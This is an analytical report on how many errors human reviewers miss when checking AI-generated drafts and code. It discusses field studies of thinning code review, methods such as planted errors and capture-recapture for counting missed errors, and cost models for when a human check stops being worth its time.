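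These percentages compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. A simple model gives a rough estimate. In it, a radiologist adopts a share m of the suggestions outright and reads the other images independently, with accuracy a. Accuracy is m + (1 − m)a when the suggestion is right and (1 − m)a when it is wrong, so the gap between the two figures equals m. On this model, inexperienced radiologists adopted 60% of the suggestions and read the rest with 49% accuracy. Very experienced ones adopted 37% and read the rest with 72% accuracy. The model assumes that radiologists either adopt a suggestion or ignore it, though real readers are probably influenced by degrees. It also assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others.

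If people adopt some answers without testing them, allowing more time per item won't help with those answers. A referee who accepts 37% of rulings on sight has a detection ceiling of at most 0.63, even if an attentive reader would spot every error. Here u is zero for some drafts and close to 1 for others, so an average checking time of five minutes would not show that some drafts went unchecked.

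The label experiments cannot rule this out, because they varied only the name on the code, whereas Dratsch and colleagues varied whether the proposed answer was right. A wrong answer under a human name might mislead people just as much. If so, the effect applies to checking drafts in general, and a curve from the review of human drafts would already include it, but a curve from factory inspection would not, because nobody gave the inspectors a verdict on each item.

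The mammogram result predates today's AI systems. Better AI makes wrong suggestions less often, but we can't infer from this how people respond to the remaining ones.

### A company that tripled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports field data that can show what happens when the review queue keeps growing. The data come from a software company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests with AI's help. They cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

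The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

Percentages understate the change, because the total grew so much. The table applies them to a company that started with 1,000 pull requests a month, and treats the figures for volume and review as if they covered the same periods:

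| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 390 | 650 |
| Human approval without a comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No human review | 110 | 990 |
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests in total than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

Reviewers could each have a fixed number of careful reviews to give, which is a simpler explanation than growing trust in AI and fits the numbers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. With a fixed number per reviewer, the share of pull requests that get a careful review should fall in proportion to the number of reviewers per pull request. This predicts a share of 39% × 1.5/3.1, or 19%, close to the 21% that He and colleagues found.

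Comparisons within the company also suggest that misplaced trust was not the main cause. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more human comments. Reviewers seem to have given less attention to all pull requests, not just the AI-written ones. These comparisons are only correlational, and developers may have used AI for different kinds of work. But if workload is the cause, telling reviewers to be more sceptical of AI will do little, because they have no more time for reviewing.

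AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to acceptance. This is elapsed time, including the nights and meetings during which the pull request waited for someone to return to it, so it doesn't show closer checking and can't be used as t in the detection model. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of revision, though the extra comments may mean that reviewers looked a little more closely.

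### Open-source reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows that reviews can take longer to arrive without the checking becoming closer. It follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests in open-source projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. An office that mistook this wait for checking time would expect much better detection, but comments on the code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%.

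Yu and colleagues think that habituation explains this better than a reasonable increase in trust. They note that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. That is weak evidence, because reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the code had improved. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. This also fits an improvement in the AI tools, all of which received updates during the year. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality, so they cannot tell whether reviewers were making less effort or the code had fewer errors.

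Studies seem to conflict on how often AI-written code gets any review at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of accepted AI-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, while the share for human-written ones stayed at about 14%.

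The findings conflict much less than they first appear to. Duma and colleagues used the same public dataset as Yu and colleagues, who describe it as covering about seven months of 2025. The 61% reported by Duma and colleagues therefore comes from roughly the period when Agarwal and colleagues also found that most AI-written changes went unreviewed. That figure also depends heavily on which projects are included. Among projects with both human-written and AI-written pull requests in the data, 29% of the AI-written ones had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. In the remaining projects, 74% of AI-written pull requests had no recorded review. Duma and colleagues counted silent approvals as no review, so someone may have read some of these changes carefully without commenting.

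A recorded review is also poor evidence of independent checking. On average, 40.1% of a project's AI-written pull requests had been reviewed only by the person who instructed the AI, and 21.5% of its human-written ones only by their author. Agarwal and colleagues note that the conclusion depends on whether the person who instructed the AI counts as the author or as an independent reader. For detecting errors, that person is probably a bit of both. They know what the code should do, so they can start checking sooner, but they may not notice mistakes in their own instructions.

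Some human comments that look like review are instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failed test. Duma and colleagues classed 26% of human comments on AI-written pull requests this way, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones in the same projects. Counting comments as a measure of attention would therefore overstate how much checking people did themselves.

### What flat revert rates can show

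As human review became much thinner at He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverted, or undone by a later change, declined slightly. One would expect thinner review to let more faulty code through, and the obvious sign would be a rise in reverts. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely, relative to their other follow-up work, to submit a bug fix in the next week or two.

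The company may have lost little. Reviewers who approved without comment may still have read carefully, and some of the lost reviews may have been on changes where there was nothing to find. AI reviewers also took over part of the work. Or the company may have lost a good deal, and reverts are too crude a measure to show it.

A worked example shows how hard the two are to separate. Suppose 10% of changes contain a defect, a review with comments catches 60% of the defects present, and a silent approval catches 10%. Human review would catch 28% of all defects before the shift and 17% after it. That is a drop of about two-fifths, but the number of defects that get past review would rise by only about 15%, from 72 per 1,000 changes to 83, because review missed most of them in the first place.

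Several things could hide a 15% rise. If the share of changes with a defect fell from 10% to 8.7%, the number getting through would stay the same. An AI reviewer that caught a fifth of the remaining defects in the changes it reviewed would also cancel the rise, given how much its coverage grew. Delayed reverts could hide more than half of the rise. Pull requests grew by about 9% a month on average, so a revert made a month after the faulty change would be counted against a total that was already about 9% larger.

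Reverts also record only the defects that somebody notices and removes by undoing the change. Programmers often leave a faulty change in place and write a fix instead. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times. The faster growth in fixes could mean more new defects, but developers may also have used AI to clear a backlog of old ones. He and colleagues had no records that would distinguish between these explanations. The growth in fixes may also be exaggerated, because they sorted pull requests partly by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do.

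The flat revert rate is therefore reasonable evidence against a surge of failures that people notice quickly, which is all He and colleagues claim, but it is poor evidence that people still check as well as they did. Even on the favourable reading, AI reviewers or better code may have made up for human reviewers finding a smaller share of the errors, and the fourth premise concerns the human check. In the example above, abolishing human review would raise the number of defects that get through by only about 40%, from 72 to 100 per 1,000. A company that planted known defects in its review queue could measure any decline in human checking directly, without waiting for a failure serious enough for someone to undo the change.

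## Counting missed errors when the right answer is unknown

The fifth premise is that somebody can count the errors checkers miss. In ordinary work nobody has a list of the errors in a batch of drafts, so a benefits office would have to plant errors, compare what two checkers find, wait for errors to surface or pay experts to check again. All four methods tend to make checkers look better than they are.

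### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long planted threats to test their security staff. A system called threat image projection inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again with the projection removed.

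Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags had a projection. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who spotted more projections also did better in the covert tests, so the projections measured skill at finding real items. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projections. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who finds 90% of projections to find 90% of real threats.

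The covert tests also show how much a detection rate depends on what the tester hides. The airport's quality team graded the tests by complexity. Buser and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that an average screener at one of the checkpoints would find 82% of guns in tests with the lowest grade, 61% in the middle grade and 35% in the highest. The team reviewed its grades after each test, when it knew the result, and this may have exaggerated the differences.

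Some projections are easier to find because they look artificial. A bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle when the other items in the tray line up. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search 600 images with projected threats, mixed with images that contained no threat. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but passing through other objects made no measurable difference. Odd angles occurred in almost one in six of the images with threats, and without them the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would rise only from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

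Familiarity with the projected images may matter more. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found a growing share of these images over the four years, but the data cannot be used to tell whether they had improved or had come to recognise the images. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of images that represent the items screeners are supposed to find.

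### Planted errors in drafts and code

An office could measure how many errors its referees miss in rulings by taking drafts that experts had already verified, introducing one error into each and slipping them into the queue. It would count how many the referees flagged and withdraw the rest before anyone received them. A software team could change a "less than" to a "less than or equal to" in correct code, as long as someone removed the bug before the code went live.

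The measured detection rate depends on the mix of seeded errors. Suppose referees find 90% of typos and 20% of wrong section numbers. An office that plants equal numbers of each will measure a rate of 55%. If nine in ten of the tool's own errors are wrong section numbers and the rest are typos, the true rate is 27%.

The office can correct for this by counting each kind of error separately. Say its referees catch 9 of the tool's own typos and 18 of its wrong section numbers. Dividing each count by the detection rate for that kind of error gives 10 typos and 90 wrong section numbers, so the referees caught 27 errors out of 100. The correction can't work for a kind of error that nobody thought to plant or that referees never find.

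Errors of the same kind also differ in how subtle they are. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers and gave the papers to twelve AI reviewers. The percentages therefore describe machines and not people, but the experiment shows how the choice of seeds affects a score. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error, for example, was a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one was a set of percentages that added up to more than 100. The table gives the average share found, leaving out two small models that found almost nothing:

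| Planted error | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Citation | Machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numerical | Astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Numerical | Machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematical | Astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Mathematical | Machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | Astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
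| General | Machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

The reviewers found more blatant errors than subtle ones in all eight rows, but the upward trend was statistically significant in only four. In the astrophysics papers, a test with only blatant citation errors would have produced a detection rate nearly three times as high as a test with only subtle ones.

General errors were hardest to find at the middle level. Zubeldia and colleagues explain that the "subtle" errors included typos and repeated words, which are easier to spot than a contradiction between a paper's methods and its results. An office that graded its seeded errors by potential harm could make the same mistake. It would be safer to test them on a few people first and grade them by how often people find them.

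Seeded errors can also be impossible to find from the document alone, as when whoever plants a wrong figure also changes every passage that contradicts it. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, argues that studies with planted errors rarely rule this out. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers, left the contradicting evidence in place and verified that each error could be found. Two older AI models still found only 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when told to verify claims, so the low rates show that the models missed errors they could have found.

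Somebody also has to decide whether a comment counts as finding the error. A referee who writes "check the legal basis" on every draft, for example, should get no credit for finding a wrong section number. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of AI judges, and a team member rescored 132 of the panel's decisions by hand. The person and the panel agreed on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the person rejected.

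Measuring one person this way takes a long time. If a referee finds 80 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% margin of error on that 80% rate is about eight percentage points either way. If 3% of drafts contain a seeded error and the referee checks twelve drafts an hour, it takes about 280 hours to encounter 100 seeded errors. An office could get an average sooner by pooling its referees' results, but to compare two checking speeds it would need enough seeded errors at each speed.

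Seeding also makes errors more common. If 1% of a tool's drafts are wrong and the office plants errors in another 3%, referees encounter about four times as many errors. Since people may miss more errors when errors are rare, the measured miss rate might not hold after the seeding stops.

### Two independent checkers

Biologists estimate the number of animals in a wood by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch are marked. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes how software teams can estimate the number of defects in the same way, by treating each inspector as one round of trapping.

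Suppose two referees check the same batch of drafts separately. Anna finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. Ben found 6 of Anna's 12, so he seems to find about half of all errors. His 10 would then be half the total, which makes 20. In general, if the checkers find n₁ and n₂ errors with m in common, the estimate is

N = n₁n₂/m = 12 × 10/6 = 20.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 errors, so about four remain. Anna's estimated detection rate is 60% and Ben's is 50%.

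If there were ten more errors that neither of them could find, Anna would still find 12 and Ben 10, with 6 in common, so the estimate would stay at 20 when the true total was 30. Anna's real detection rate would be 40% and Ben's 33%, and together they would have found 53% of the errors, not 80%. Errors that look right can easily cause this. If both referees read the drafts without opening the regulations, neither can detect a wrong section number, and a third referee who worked the same way wouldn't help.

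The method measures p(t)/A instead of the detection curve p(t), because it counts only errors that the checkers could have found. An office that used it at several speeds could therefore learn κ and t0 but not the ceiling, A, which may be the biggest unknown for AI drafts.

The estimate is also too low when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a batch has 20 easy errors, which each referee finds 80% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each referee finds 18 errors, 13 of which the other also finds. The estimate is therefore 18 × 18/13, or about 25, although the batch contains 40 errors.

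Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on inspections of software requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors they were rather inaccurate. The earlier *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reached the same conclusion about small teams. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but even then the inspections provide little information about the hard ones if nobody finds any of them.

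An office could use past inspections to learn how far the estimates fall short, then scale new estimates up. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam proposed such a correction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* and reported that it improved the estimates. Briand and colleagues also tried to calibrate their estimates on past inspections, but found theoretical limits to the approach, which their data confirmed. Calibration is harder still for AI drafts, because an update to the tool can change the share of errors that nobody sees.

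Zubeldia and colleagues knew how many errors they had planted, so their benchmark can be used to test the simple formula. Two of their best AI reviewers found 36 and 41 of the 45 numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. The correlation between their findings was only about 0.04, which implies that they found about 33 of the same errors. The formula then gives 36 × 41/33, or about 45, the correct total. Across all 177 errors in those papers, the correlation was 0.27, and the formula gives about 155, which is 12% too low. Part of the shortfall arises because both reviewers found citation errors much harder to detect than numerical ones, so an office should estimate each kind separately.

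The two reviewers also worked differently. One had to retrieve and read cited papers, while the other could have done so but never did. An office could similarly have one referee read the draft and another start from the case file. They would be less likely to miss the same errors than two referees who both read the draft.

Small counts make the estimate unstable. If Anna and Ben had found 5 errors in common instead of 6, the estimate would be 24, and with 7 it would be 17. When errors are rare, they are likely to have none in common, and then the formula gives no answer. Adding up the counts from many drafts helps, and it loses no information for this purpose, according to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017). The paper also offers a different method for cases where inspectors recorded how many defects they found in each item but nobody recorded which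 ones they had in common.

### Errors that surface later

Reverts, complaints and retractions come from errors the tool actually made, so nobody has to guess which errors to plant. They can also reveal a kind of error that no checker was looking for. But many errors are never discovered, and counting only those that are makes the check look better than it was, as with the code reviews scored against defects found in testing.

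The errors that surface are also a biased sample. Claimants have a strong reason to appeal when they are wrongly refused benefits, and a reason to keep quiet when they are wrongly paid. Some errors prevent the complaint that would reveal them. For example, if a draft omits the warning about the 15-day limit for appeals, the employer may miss the deadline and never challenge the ruling.

Later discovery is also slow. Suppose referees miss 40 errors in January, 20 of them will eventually surface, and the average wait is a year. If each of those 20 has the same chance of surfacing in any month until it is found, only four or five will be known after three months, and about 13 after a year. By then the office may have updated the tool, and the count will apply to a version it no longer uses.

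### Experts who check again

An office could instead take a random sample of drafts that referees have passed and give experts ample time to check them. Lijo recommends a blind audit of finished work, in which the auditor doesn't know whether a person used AI to do it. Hiding the first referee's opinion also matters, because an auditor who sees that a colleague has approved a draft may check it less carefully.

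Experts may miss the same errors as the referees. If ten of 30 errors can't be detected from the draft alone, an expert who reads only the draft can find at most 20. A referee who found 12 will then seem to have caught at least 60% of the errors, when the true figure is 40%. An expert with more time but the same method mainly finds what the referee would have found by reading for longer. The audit of dictated medical notes was more convincing because the researchers went back to the recordings.

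Auditors also raise false alarms, which matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain ten errors, and an auditor finds nine of them but wrongly objects to 2% of the sound drafts. The auditor will report about 29 errors, about 20 of them false. The office would conclude that its tool is wrong nearly three times as often as it is, and would blame its referees for missing errors that didn't exist. Requiring auditors to cite the passage or regulation that proves each error would help.

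Experts may also disagree about what counts as an error. Zubeldia and colleagues measured agreement among their AI judges. The correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.90 to 0.93 when they had a list of the planted errors and had to decide whether a review had mentioned them, but from 0.32 to 0.58 when they had no list and had to decide whether a reviewer's objection to an unaltered paper was valid. Human experts may agree more or less than these models did, but an office should have two experts judge some of the same drafts independently before it treats either expert's verdict as correct.

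### What a clean audit shows

An audit that finds no errors can put an upper limit on the error rate, but it can't prove that the rate is zero. If a share q of drafts is wrong and the auditor never misses an error, the chance that n randomly chosen drafts are all sound is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of q that makes this chance 5%, which is q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

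| Audited drafts, all sound | Error rate is at most (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 352 | 0.85% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

The figure of 352 comes from an example of Lijo's in which checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. If each audit took an hour, one expert would need about nine weeks to show that a tool had reached that level.

Even a tool that is good enough will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, the chance that all 352 drafts are sound is 17%. An office that decided in advance to allow one error would need about 560 drafts to support the same claim.

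The rule also assumes that the auditor finds every error. If the auditor finds only half, 352 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. If the auditor never opens the regulations, every draft could contain a wrong section number and still pass. The sample must also come from the same kind of work and the same version of the tool as the drafts the office wants to stop checking.

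An audit that finds no errors in drafts the referees passed can also give a minimum for their detection rate. Suppose referees correctly flag 2% of all drafts as wrong, and an audit of 352 of the drafts they passed finds no errors. At most about 0.85% of drafts then passed with an error, so the referees caught at least 2/(2 + 0.85), or about 70%, of the faulty drafts. If they had flagged only 0.2%, the same audit result would give a minimum of only about 19%. As the tool improves, the office needs larger audits to show that its referees are still catching errors.

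### Which method for which error

The fifth premise holds for errors that an office can plant or can confirm by checking a record. An office can easily plant contradictions, wrong section numbers, and omissions of something every ruling must contain. For visible errors, two independent checkers may be enough to estimate how many were missed, because these errors vary less in how hard they are to find. This method also doesn't require anyone to plant errors.

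Some lookup errors are hard to imitate, such as citing a real precedent for something it doesn't quite support. For these, it is worth having an expert open every source in a small random sample of drafts. An expert check is also worthwhile for catching an overlooked letter in the case file, which the expert is more likely to notice if they work out the ruling from the file before reading the draft.

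The office has to rely on complaints and reversals to find errors that no checker or auditor would recognise. These give only a minimum count, but when one reveals a new kind of error, the office can plant errors of that kind and measure how often its referees miss them.

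## The rate at which a human check stops adding value

An office that can count missed errors can also work out whether finding them is worth the time. Three different rates could count as the limit for checking too fast, and they are easy to confuse. At the best rate, a check saves the most time per draft after subtracting the time it takes. The break-even rate is the fastest at which a check still saves more time than it takes. At some even faster rate, a checker may start to make the drafts worse, because the sound drafts they spoil over false alarms outnumber the faulty drafts they repair. A checker working between the best rate and the break-even rate is going too fast, but the check is still worth doing.

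### What one check is worth

Let L be the number of minutes saved by catching an error. In the main example of Lijo's October 2026 preprint, an error that gets through costs 600 minutes to put right later, while one that the checker catches costs 10 minutes to repair, so L = 590. If a share q of drafts contain an error and the checker finds a share p(t) of the errors in t minutes, the net value of a check is

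v(t) = q·p(t)·L − t.

Suppose 2% of drafts are wrong, κ is five minutes, the ceiling is 1 and there is no start-up time. A five-minute check finds 63% of errors and saves 0.02 × 0.63 × 590, or about 7.5 minutes per draft. The check itself takes five minutes, so the office gains about 2.5 minutes per draft.

With A = 1 and t0 = 0, the formula becomes v(t) = qL(1 − e^(−t/κ)) − t. Each further minute of checking saves (qL/κ)e^(−t/κ) minutes. This saving is highest at the start, when it equals qL/κ, so checking can save more time than it takes only if qL/κ is greater than 1. That requires q to exceed κ/L = 5/590, or about 0.85%. The best time to stop is when another minute of checking would save exactly one minute, at t = κ ln(qL/κ). If q is 2%, that is after 4.3 minutes, a rate of 14 drafts an hour.

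If q is above 0.85%, working faster than the best rate shrinks the benefit but never makes it negative, because a hurried checker on this curve gives up only the later, less productive part of the search. At 60 drafts an hour, the office still gains 1.1 minutes per draft, and a check of 1.2 seconds gains 1.6 seconds. The office loses time only if the checker spends more than 10.3 minutes on a draft.

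Lijo concludes from the same equations that a checker who always stops at the best time leaves errors in κ/L of the drafts, or 0.85%, whether the tool gets 2% wrong or 10%. Lowering the tool's error rate from 10% to 2% only shortens the best check from 12.3 minutes to 4.3. The result is exact only if detection is exponential and the checker reads for the full time even after finding an error.

The office also loses time when a referee misjudges the tool's error rate. If the referee believes the rate is q/m when it is really q, the office loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, as long as the referee still does some checking. Suppose 2% of drafts are wrong. A referee who believes 1% are wrong stops after 50 seconds, and the office loses 1.5 of the 2.5 minutes it could have gained. A referee who believes 4% are wrong checks for too long, but the office loses only about one minute.

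### Two minutes of reading first

A referee who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes to read a 500-word draft. That speed is an assumption, and a referee could notice a typo in the first line well before finishing. But they can't know that the draft omits a warning until they have read to the end. For errors like that, t0 is about two minutes, and the net value is

v(t) = qL(1 − e^(−(t − 2)/5)) − t for t above 2, and v(t) = −t otherwise.

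The table compares the two curves at an error rate of 2%, so that qL = 11.8:

| Minutes per draft | Drafts per hour | Net minutes gained, t0 = 0 | Errors found, t0 = 2 | Net minutes gained, t0 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 24 | 2.1 | 10% | −1.4 |
| 4.2 | 14 | 2.5 | 36% | 0 |
| 6.3 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 58% | 0.5 |
| 8.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 74% | 0 |
| 12 | 5 | −1.3 | 86% | −1.8 |

With a two-minute start-up time, checking is worthwhile only if the referee spends between about 4.2 and 8.7 minutes on each draft. The equation v(t) = 0 has no simple solution, but substitution confirms these limits. At 4.2 minutes, for example, the referee finds 35.6% of errors, and 11.8 × 0.356 equals the 4.2 minutes spent. The break-even rate is therefore about 14 drafts an hour, almost exactly the best rate for a referee with no start-up time.

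The start-up time also raises the minimum error rate at which a check is worthwhile. The best checking time is now 2 + 5 ln(qL/5), and the value at that time is qL − 7 − 5 ln(qL/5). If x = qL/5, the value is zero when x − ln x = 1.4, which gives x = 2.18 and q = 2.18 × 5/590, or about 1.85%. If a smaller share of drafts is wrong, checking isn't worthwhile at any speed.

| Error rate | Best rate (drafts per hour) | Net minutes gained at best rate | Break-even rate (drafts per hour) |
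|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 3% | 7.2 | 4.4 | 21 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 13.6 | 25 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 39.7 | 27 |

As errors become more common, the best rate falls and the break-even rate rises. But the break-even rate cannot reach 30 checks an hour, because at that speed the referee spends the whole check reading. In general, it stays below 60/t0, however common or serious the errors are.

A ceiling below 1 has the same effect as a lower error rate, because qA replaces q in the formula. If A is 0.6, the minimum error rate rises from 0.85% to 1.4% without a start-up time, and from 1.85% to 3.1% with one. If a tool gets 2% of drafts wrong, a check with a two-minute start-up time would then not be worth doing at any speed.

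Few offices know L, but they can calculate how large it must be for a check to break even: L = t/(q·p(t)). At 24 drafts an hour and an error rate of 2%, a referee with the two-minute start-up time would have to save about 22 hours with each error caught. A manager may find it easier to judge whether catching a wrong ruling saves more than 22 hours of work than to estimate L exactly.

### Checkers who spoil sound drafts

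Lijo's model has no false alarms, which the preprint lists as a limitation. If a checker wrongly objects to a share f of sound drafts, and each objection costs F minutes on average, the net value becomes

v(t) = q·p(t)·L − (1 − q)·f·F − t.

When q is 2% and start-up takes two minutes, the best possible check gains only half a minute per draft. If each false alarm wastes ten minutes, a false alarm rate of just over 5% cancels that gain.

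Some false alarms introduce errors as well as wasting time, as when a referee "corrects" a section number that was already right. Suppose the tool gets 5% of drafts wrong, and the referee spoils 0.5% of the sound ones, each of which loses 600 minutes. The best rate is still 5.5 drafts an hour, but the break-even rate falls from 25 to 19. Above 24 an hour, the referee leaves more errors than the tool made, because they find fewer than 9.5% of the tool's errors, too few to offset the sound drafts they spoil.

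As checking speeds up, it reaches the break-even rate before the harmful one. If spoiling a draft does at least as much harm as catching an error does good, a checker who spoils as many drafts as they repair provides no net benefit to justify their time, so the check must have stopped being worthwhile at a slower speed.

These examples hold the false alarm rate constant. If hurried referees object on a hunch more often, they reach both limits at slower speeds. If they instead approve drafts more readily, false alarms fall along with detection, and the check may become useless without ever becoming harmful.

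### Why the fastest checks matter most

Suppose an office plants errors in drafts and finds that reviewers catch about 80% of them at six drafts an hour and 97% at three. A start-up time of two minutes and a κ of five minutes would produce those rates, but a start-up time of zero and a κ of six minutes would produce 81% and 96%. Distinguishing the two curves would take thousands of planted errors.

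At 24 drafts an hour, however, the first curve gives 10% detection and the second 34%. With q at 2%, a check at that pace loses 1.4 minutes per draft on the first curve and gains 1.5 on the second. The office could not tell from its careful measurements at slow speeds whether its fast check was worth keeping.

The shape of the curve at high speed also determines how a busy office should divide its checking time. With no start-up time, a referee finds the most errors per hour by skimming every draft, since the first moments of each check are the most productive. With a two-minute start-up time, a referee who skims spends most of the hour on initial reading, and detection per minute is highest at about 5.9 minutes a draft. If 24 drafts arrive each hour, a referee who spends about six minutes on each of ten randomly chosen drafts finds 2.4 times as many errors as one who skims all 24, but leaves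 14 drafts unchecked.

Existing research provides little evidence about which situation an office is in. Kemerer and Paulk's programmers chose their own speeds, Wen and colleagues used one time limit per task, and Sokolovskaya's radiologists went no faster than twice their normal speed. McCann's straight line for code inspection fits poorly at very high speeds. An experimenter could find out by measuring how often people detect the same errors under several very short time limits.

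### When other drafts are waiting

The analysis so far includes only the time the referee spends checking. Bartolucci and Vivo's model of an office, published in May 2026, also includes the time lost by everyone whose draft is waiting.

Slightly longer checks can make drafts wait much longer. Suppose eight drafts arrive at random each hour for one referee. If each check takes 6.3 minutes, the referee is busy 84% of the time, and a draft waits about 17 minutes on average before its check starts. If each check takes seven minutes, the referee is busy 93% of the time, and the average wait almost triples to 49 minutes. At seven and a half minutes or more, the queue grows without limit.

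Let θ be the total cost of a minute of review, with θ = 1 when nobody is waiting. The net value of a review is q·p(t)·L − θt. If there is no start-up time, checking is worthwhile only if q exceeds θκ/L. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a threshold of the same form, with θ as the cost of the delay alone. They then calculate θ from the queue, because longer reviews cause longer waits, which raise θ.

In one numerical example, risky drafts became more common while everything else stayed the same. The average wait more than doubled, and the minimum risk at which a draft was worth reviewing rose from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of being wrong would therefore be reviewed before the change but not after it. Reviewers in this model skip some medium-risk drafts to minimise total cost, not out of carelessness. The result depends on assumed numbers, so it shows what could happen in a congested office,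 not how often it does.

Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewers also shorten the reviews they still do. A start-up time limits how much shorter reviews can usefully get. When θ is 1.5, a 3% error rate has the same best and break-even rates as a 2% rate with no queue. The best rate therefore rises from 7.2 drafts an hour to 9.5, while the break-even rate falls from 21 to 14. With a queue, the office has more reason to check faster, but very fast checks are no longer worth doing. Beyond a modest increase in speed, checking fewer drafts is better than speeding up further.

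Errors that come back can also lengthen the queue, even if AI saves time on average. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With an AI draft, it takes half an hour of review, plus a long repair in the 15% of cases where an error gets through, for an average of 51 minutes. The occasional long repair holds up everything behind it, so AI lengthens the average wait unless the office was already busy more than about 76% of the time.

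### The 1.2-second review at Cigna

According to internal documents cited in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023), doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared the treatment with the diagnosis and flagged mismatches, and doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

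At an average of 1.2 seconds each, doctors would review 3,000 denials an hour, and 300,000 would take only 100 hours of their time. If a doctor needs longer than 1.2 seconds to take in a claim, detection is zero and the review is above the break-even rate, whatever the values of q and L. The review wouldn't make the decisions worse, because a doctor who signs everything raises no false alarms. On the curve with no start-up time, the same review would find 0.4% of wrongful denials and might just break even, which is a good reason not to trust that curve at such speeds.

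Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said PxDx was a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Its web page about the process says that PxDx covers about 50 tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it handles are paid automatically, and that it only matches codes and uses no AI. The 94% figure doesn't show how carefully doctors review the denials. If PxDx only matches codes, the case can still illustrate the definitions, but it isn't evidence about AI errors.

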